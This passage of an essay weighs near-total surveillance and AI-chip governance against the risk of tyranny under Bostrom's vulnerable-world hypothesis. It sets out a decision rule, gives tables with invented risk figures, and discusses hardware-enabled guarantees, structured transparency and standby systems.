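A government that can stop nearly every terrorist plot can also stop nearly every rebellion. Tyrannies have usually ended through uprisings, coups, foreign defeat or quarrels among the rulers. Near-total surveillance would make uprisings and coups much harder, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or an interest group captured such a government, political progress might end permanently, because the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

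Surveillance would also do harm even if officials were honest. Bostrom expects that people might become guarded and conventional if they believed everything they said was recorded, and that those with unpopular beliefs could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous. This would weaken one protection against tyranny, because opposition to a government usually begins in private conversations.

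A system that controls nearly every computer could fail everywhere at once. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* describes proposals for "kill switches" that could disable AI chips remotely, and notes that a criminal who took control of one could shut down legitimate users. If every computer had such a switch, one stolen key might stop hospitals, banks and power stations around the world.

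The people who run the system are another weakness. If ten million officials and soldiers had computers that nobody else monitored, about ten of them would belong to the apocalyptic residual, at Bostrom's rate of one person in a million. Others who shared its aims would have a strong reason to apply for those jobs.

### The state that refuses

Bostrom argues that if a single release of a germ could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to lack the machinery to prevent it. A country might refuse to build that machinery because its constitution protects privacy. Even if it were well governed in every other respect, its neighbors would still see it as resembling a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

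Universal agreement is a demanding condition. The United Nations has 193 member states. If each independently had a 99% chance of keeping to the system, the chance that all of them would do so would be only 14%. Even at 99.9% each, it would be 82%.

Peter Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refused to let others track the AI chips in their data centers. But if a home computer were powerful enough to be dangerous, even a small country could contain millions of such machines. The danger to other countries would then depend largely on whether foreigners could use those machines over the internet. Other states might cut off the country's internet connections, but that would not stop an attacker who lived or traveled there.

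States also have reasons to refuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that countries with few or no AI data centers would have little say in the rules, and that some governments already suspect such schemes of protecting American dominance. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and might not let inspectors into military data centers. Individuals expecting a ban could also hoard old computers.

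Someone would therefore have to compel the states that refused. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of his argument, it would suffice for one superpower to become strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency. But a country with nuclear weapons might fight rather than submit. Carlsmith warns that coercion raises the risk of war between great powers, which could threaten humanity's future. That risk should be counted among the dangers of coverage, along with tyranny.

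### Whether surveillance would increase the danger

Some critics argue that near-total surveillance would fail even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok observes that states have caused the disasters closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's people. A global surveillance state would have to hold power for centuries, and Tabarrok expects it would do so by crushing dissent, blaming scapegoats and suppressing inventions that threatened its rulers. He expects it would also seek nuclear weapons, powerful AI and other dangerous technologies.

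That history shows that states can be extremely dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that they would remain more dangerous than individuals, because individuals have never had the means to kill billions. Surveillance also need not stop technological progress. Bostrom thinks that, combined with effective global governance, it could make continued progress safe. But Tabarrok is right that a government with the power to prevent a disaster won't necessarily use it well. Governments keep wasteful farm subsidies because a small group benefits and everyone else pays only a little. Rulers would have a stronger interest in preventing a pandemic that could kill them too, though they might neglect dangers they could shelter from.

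Tabarrok would rather speed up progress so that antidotes arrive sooner. If a dangerous invention would appear in ten years and its antidote in twenty, doubling the pace of research would cut the gap between them from ten years to five. That helps only if people can also produce and distribute the antidote quickly.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that surveillance could create more people who want to destroy civilization. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance becomes oppressive, oppression radicalizes people, and the authorities respond with more surveillance.

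A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect. But the attacker model from earlier shows how large it would have to be to cancel the benefit of coverage. If each attacker can try 100 machines, 99% coverage stops only 37% of attackers, so a 58% rise in their number would be enough. At 90% coverage, almost any rise would leave the world worse off. At 99.99%, the number of attackers would have to grow about a hundredfold. A system is therefore most likely to backfire while it is half-built, a stage every system must go through. Ćirković accepts that something like the Panopticon might still be necessary in an unlucky world, but would first try to identify dangerous technologies in advance and to deradicalize people.

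In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would get to speak for humanity, and worry that a global security elite would present its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a particular threat can end when the threat does, but there will always be some risk of a future catastrophe. These concerns are a good reason to insist on rules about who decides and when the powers expire, but they don't refute the case for coverage, since people everywhere share an interest in not dying in a pandemic.

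Opponents of strict chip controls object to the comparison with nuclear safeguards. Inspectors can guard uranium without monitoring anyone who uses electricity. AI chips go directly to people and companies that use them for many purposes, so controlling how the chips are used means controlling those users. These critics think that draconian controls could make an irreversible catastrophe more likely, by giving some government the means to stay in power permanently.

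### A rule for deciding

These objections would be decisive if coverage always added more risk than it removed, and irrelevant if it never did. The comparison can be written as a rule. Near-total coverage is worth having only if:

L − C > t × w

L is the risk of catastrophe with layered measures alone, and C is the risk that remains after adding near-total coverage. t is the risk of tyranny that coverage adds, and w is how bad that tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. The risks of war and of a worldwide shutdown also belong on the right-hand side, as do harms that are certain, such as lost privacy.

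Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers leave a 5% risk of catastrophe per century. Coverage would reduce that to 1% but add a 3% risk of an equally bad tyranny. It would be slightly better than layers alone, because it would remove four percentage points of risk and add three. If better layers left only a 3% risk, coverage would be worse, because it would remove two points and add three. The next table shows how the answer depends on w.

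| How bad the tyranny is compared with the catastrophe | Coverage wins only if layers leave a risk above |
|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 1.75% |
| Half as bad | 2.5% |
| Equally bad | 4% |
| Twice as bad | 7% |

People will disagree about w. Tyranny may be less bad than extinction because survivors might one day overthrow it, but some critics reply that a permanent tyranny full of suffering could be worse than no future at all. The kind of catastrophe also matters. Civilization might recover from the death of 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but by definition it would never recover from a permanent tyranny.

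The 3% figure is also quite optimistic. It implies only about a 1 in 3,300 chance each year that tyrants take over the system. If the annual chance were 1 in 1,000, the risk over a century would be 9.5%, and coverage would add more risk than it removed even if it eliminated the whole 5% risk of catastrophe.

Coverage that falls short of its target would do worse still. A tyrant can control a population while missing one person in a hundred, but a gap of that size may let most attackers through when the danger is a weakest-link one. If a refusing state or a faulty chip left the risk of catastrophe at 3% instead of 1%, the added risk of tyranny would probably be as high as if coverage had met its target, and coverage would be worse than having none.

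Some considerations make t smaller. The term counts only the risk that coverage adds, and Carlsmith points out that AI development could concentrate power dangerously without coverage. Bostrom suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a more reckless one during a crisis. Layers would need the same scrutiny if they included secret police or harsh limits on research.

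The rule is useful even though nobody can estimate these risks to within a percentage point, because it shows what each side has to argue. Supporters of coverage have to show both that layers would leave a large risk and that coverage would reduce it. Opponents have to show more than that surveillance is dangerous, because doing without it may be more dangerous.

### Designs that reveal less

Engineers may be able to reduce t by giving the authorities less information. Bostrom mentions "structured transparency," in which officials see only what they need and several independent parties must consent before the system operates. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the problem into parts. Input privacy lets people process information together without seeing one another's data. Output privacy prevents anyone from working backward from the answer to the data.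 Verification gives people grounds to trust the data and the result.

Detectives who want to know which phones were near several crime scenes would ordinarily collect every number from every scene. Cryptographers have designed a way to compare encrypted lists of those numbers and reveal only the ones that appear on all of them. A computer might similarly prove that it had not run a forbidden model without disclosing what it had run.

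*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to build this into AI chips. A tamper-proof enclosure would contain both the chip and a second processor that checks how people use the chip. The second processor could prove to others that the chip had followed a rule, or enforce the rule itself. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), developers could show they had complied without revealing sensitive details of their work, and engineers could update the checks as AI changed.

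If chips only blocked forbidden uses and reported nothing, there would be no central record of what people did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that confidence currently requires accounting for nearly all AI chips, but that with strong mechanisms on the chips, governments might not need to know where they are.

However, these designs were not meant for home computers. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They accept that malicious people could still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power. That is tolerable if the main danger comes from the most powerful models, but it leaves the weakest-link problem unsolved.

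Aarne and Petrie's inspection plan is more likely to detect a large batch of compromised devices than a single one. If testers examined one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but a single compromised device would escape inspection 99.9% of the time. Other checks might catch it, but Aarne and Petrie say that compromising one device may be enough to extract a powerful model from the protected system.

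Governments would also have to trust the hardware. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening encryption standards, and rivals would fear similar backdoors in a chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock itself if the processors disagreed. That could prevent either bloc from using a backdoor in its own processor, unless the blocs colluded.

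Owners would lose some control over their hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that sealed enclosures could prevent developers from reaching their chips to repair them. Sealing home computers in the same way could end independent repair and much experimentation.

Privacy also doesn't guarantee freedom, because a chip that never reported anything could still refuse to run encrypted messaging or an opposition party's software if somebody changed its rules. The work on structured transparency treats who has the authority to change the flow of information as a separate question. Aarne and Petrie would require several approvers to agree on new rules, with a basic set to fall back on as a kind of bill of rights. This makes abuse harder, but one approver could block an urgent update when a new danger appeared.

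### Building the capacity before it is needed

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build any of this if they waited for proof of danger. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, and international agreements can take decades. The superpowers achieved only limited disarmament during the Cold War, even though everyone recognized the danger of nuclear annihilation throughout it.

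He considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and considers even this dangerous, because a future government would only have to switch the system on. He quotes a warning about cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and still there when worse officials took over.

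The choice depends on how likely a timely warning is. In the invented case, suppose the 5% risk comes from a 10% chance that a weakest-link danger will emerge and a 50% chance that it then causes a catastrophe despite the layers. Coverage would cut the 50% to 10%. As before, running it adds a 3% risk of an equally bad tyranny, while a system on standby might add 1% or 3%. The last column adds the risks of catastrophe and tyranny.

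| Policy | Chance of a warning in time to act | Catastrophe | Added tyranny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers only | Not relevant | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Run coverage now | Not relevant | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Wait, then build | 20% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| Wait, then build | 50% | 3% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Keep on standby, if that adds 1% | 80% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Keep on standby, if that adds 3% | 80% | 1.8% | 3% | 4.8% |

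Waiting beats running coverage immediately if the chance of a timely warning is above about 27%, because in most cases the danger never appears and nobody has to build the system. Standby, in which the system is built but kept switched off, does best if keeping it off makes it safer. If a tyrant could turn it on as easily as an honest government could, standby is worse than waiting and almost as bad as doing nothing beyond the layers.

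Waiting can undermine measures that depend on new hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that the stock of chips without such mechanisms grows with every year of delay. Peter Barnett adds that nobody may recognize the point of no return when it comes, so governments should act conservatively. But people can support his proposals, or Carlsmith's similar idea of "building the brakes," without supporting the monitoring of home computers.

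Bostrom himself says it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and protecting whistleblowers. These measures restrict freedom much less and reduce L, so near-total coverage would need a stronger justification. Governments could also fund research on private, tamper-proof chips without requiring them in every computer. This research would shorten the time needed to respond to a warning without giving anyone a finished surveillance system.

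A government that built a standby system could decide before any crisis what evidence would justify switching it on. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, under which powers lapse on a fixed date. For a standby system, the lapse would have to physically disable the machinery, because a government that intended to abuse it could ignore a legal expiry date.
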